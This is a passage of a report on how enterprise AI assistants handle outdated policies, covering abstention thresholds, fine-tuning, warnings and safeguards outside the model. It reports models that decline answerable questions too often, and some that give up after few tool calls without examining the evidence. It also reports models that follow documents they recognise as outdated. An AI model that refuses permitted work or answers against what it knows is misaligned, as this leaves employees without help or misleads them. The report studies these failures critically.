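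Joren and colleagues then built a separate component to decide when to answer. It predicts whether an answer will be wrong, based on whether the context is sufficient and how likely the model thinks it is to be right. The system answers only if the predicted risk of error is below a cut-off, which a company could set according to how serious mistakes would be. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10% in the better cases, but made no difference for one model and dataset. To handle outdated policies, the component would need at least one more input, such as the time since a policy was last confirmed.

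Training the model itself worked less well. The researchers took training questions with insufficient context, replaced their answers with "I don't know" until these made up a fifth of all training answers, and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the data. On one dataset, its abstention rate fell from 11.8% before training to 2.2%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Zhou and colleagues also found overconfidence after supervised fine-tuning.

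### Assistants that decline too often

An assistant that keeps declining is of little use, and employees will go back to asking colleagues, who may also remember the old limit. The threshold formula understates this problem because it gives declining a score of zero. If declining carries a penalty of *s*, the threshold falls to (*c* − *s*)/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 4 and *s* at 0.25, the threshold is 0.75, and the policy confirmed 90 days ago passes.

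Some current models decline too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the right option was listed, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the right option with a wrong one raised these rates by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points. The models differed much more in how readily they abstained overall than in how much a missing answer raised their abstention rate.

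Models can recognise when evidence is insufficient without often declining questions they could answer. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on changes in land use, with satellite images and other tools available. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol each correctly replied "insufficient evidence" in 35 of the 36 runs where that was the right answer, and wrongly gave that reply in fewer than 5% of runs on recognition questions. GPT-6 Astra was correct in all 36 runs, but wrongly declined to answer in 38.8% of the recognition runs.

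GPT-6 Astra and two similar models made a median of two or three tool calls before giving up, mostly without looking at an image, compared with five to ten when they answered. This is a good reason to run the live check before deciding to decline. A company should also repeat its tests whenever it changes models, since GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly declined 29.7% of the recognition runs, compared with 4.6% for GPT-6 Sol. The number of retrieved records matters too, as results on the unanswerable questions in MMEnterprise-Bench showed.

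### Readers who skip the date

Putting a date on an answer protects only the employees who notice it. A link to the policy is also a weak safeguard if hardly anyone opens it. Chen and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time, though employees with money at stake may check more often.

How much this matters depends on how harmful a mistake would be. For the policy confirmed 90 days ago, suppose that employees who check get the right answer, worth 0.8 after subtracting the effort of checking (an invented figure), and that the rest ignore the date. If *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 4, giving a dated answer is better than giving none when about one employee in ten checks. If *c* is 9, six in ten would have to check. When a mistake would do serious harm, it is therefore safer for the assistant to withhold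 the number and refer the employee to the policy's owner.

Employees soon stop noticing a warning that appears under every reply. An assistant could reserve warnings for answers that fall short of the threshold, and put the date in the same sentence as the limit so that an employee who copies the answer into an email will probably copy the date too.

### Making the decision outside the model

A model may identify a document as outdated and still follow it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found this with old medical recommendations. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar for reasoning models, which answered unsolvable problems even though their internal activity reflected that the problems were unsolvable.

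Asking the model to be careful may therefore not be enough. Ordinary software can compare the dates, delete lapsed passages and apply the threshold before the model writes anything. If no passage survives, the software can send a fixed reply with the owner's name, so the model has no outdated number to repeat. This depends on correct dates. If nobody has checked them, it may be better to include them in the prompt and let the model weigh them, since large models reliably followed a stated end date in tests by Ahmed and colleagues.

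### Tested and proposed safeguards

The experiments on these safeguards used public question sets, constructed documents or consumer services. None of them tested a company's own assistant in daily use.

| Safeguard | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Scheduled syncs, date filters and boosts for recent files | Available in enterprise products, according to the vendors' documentation |
| Removing versions not in force on the reference date | Tested on German statutes |
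| Stating in the prompt when a rule ended | Tested on 50 reversals in official guidance |
| A separate component that decides when to answer | Tested on public question sets |
| Training a model to abstain | Tested on small models, with poor transfer |
| A system prompt that encourages "I don't know" | Tested on AbstentionBench |
| Expiry times with a compulsory check | Standard in web caching, a proposal for company policies |
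| Automatic referral to a page's owner | A proposal |

The documentation shows that the product features exist, not how many outdated answers they prevent. Vendors may have measured this privately.

A company can run its own small test. It could take 200 questions that employees recently asked and have the owners of the relevant policies write down the right answer for the day each was asked. Comparing these with the assistant's replies would show how many answers were outdated and how many refusals were needless. The owners could also estimate what each mistake would have cost, and those estimates would replace the invented values of *c*.
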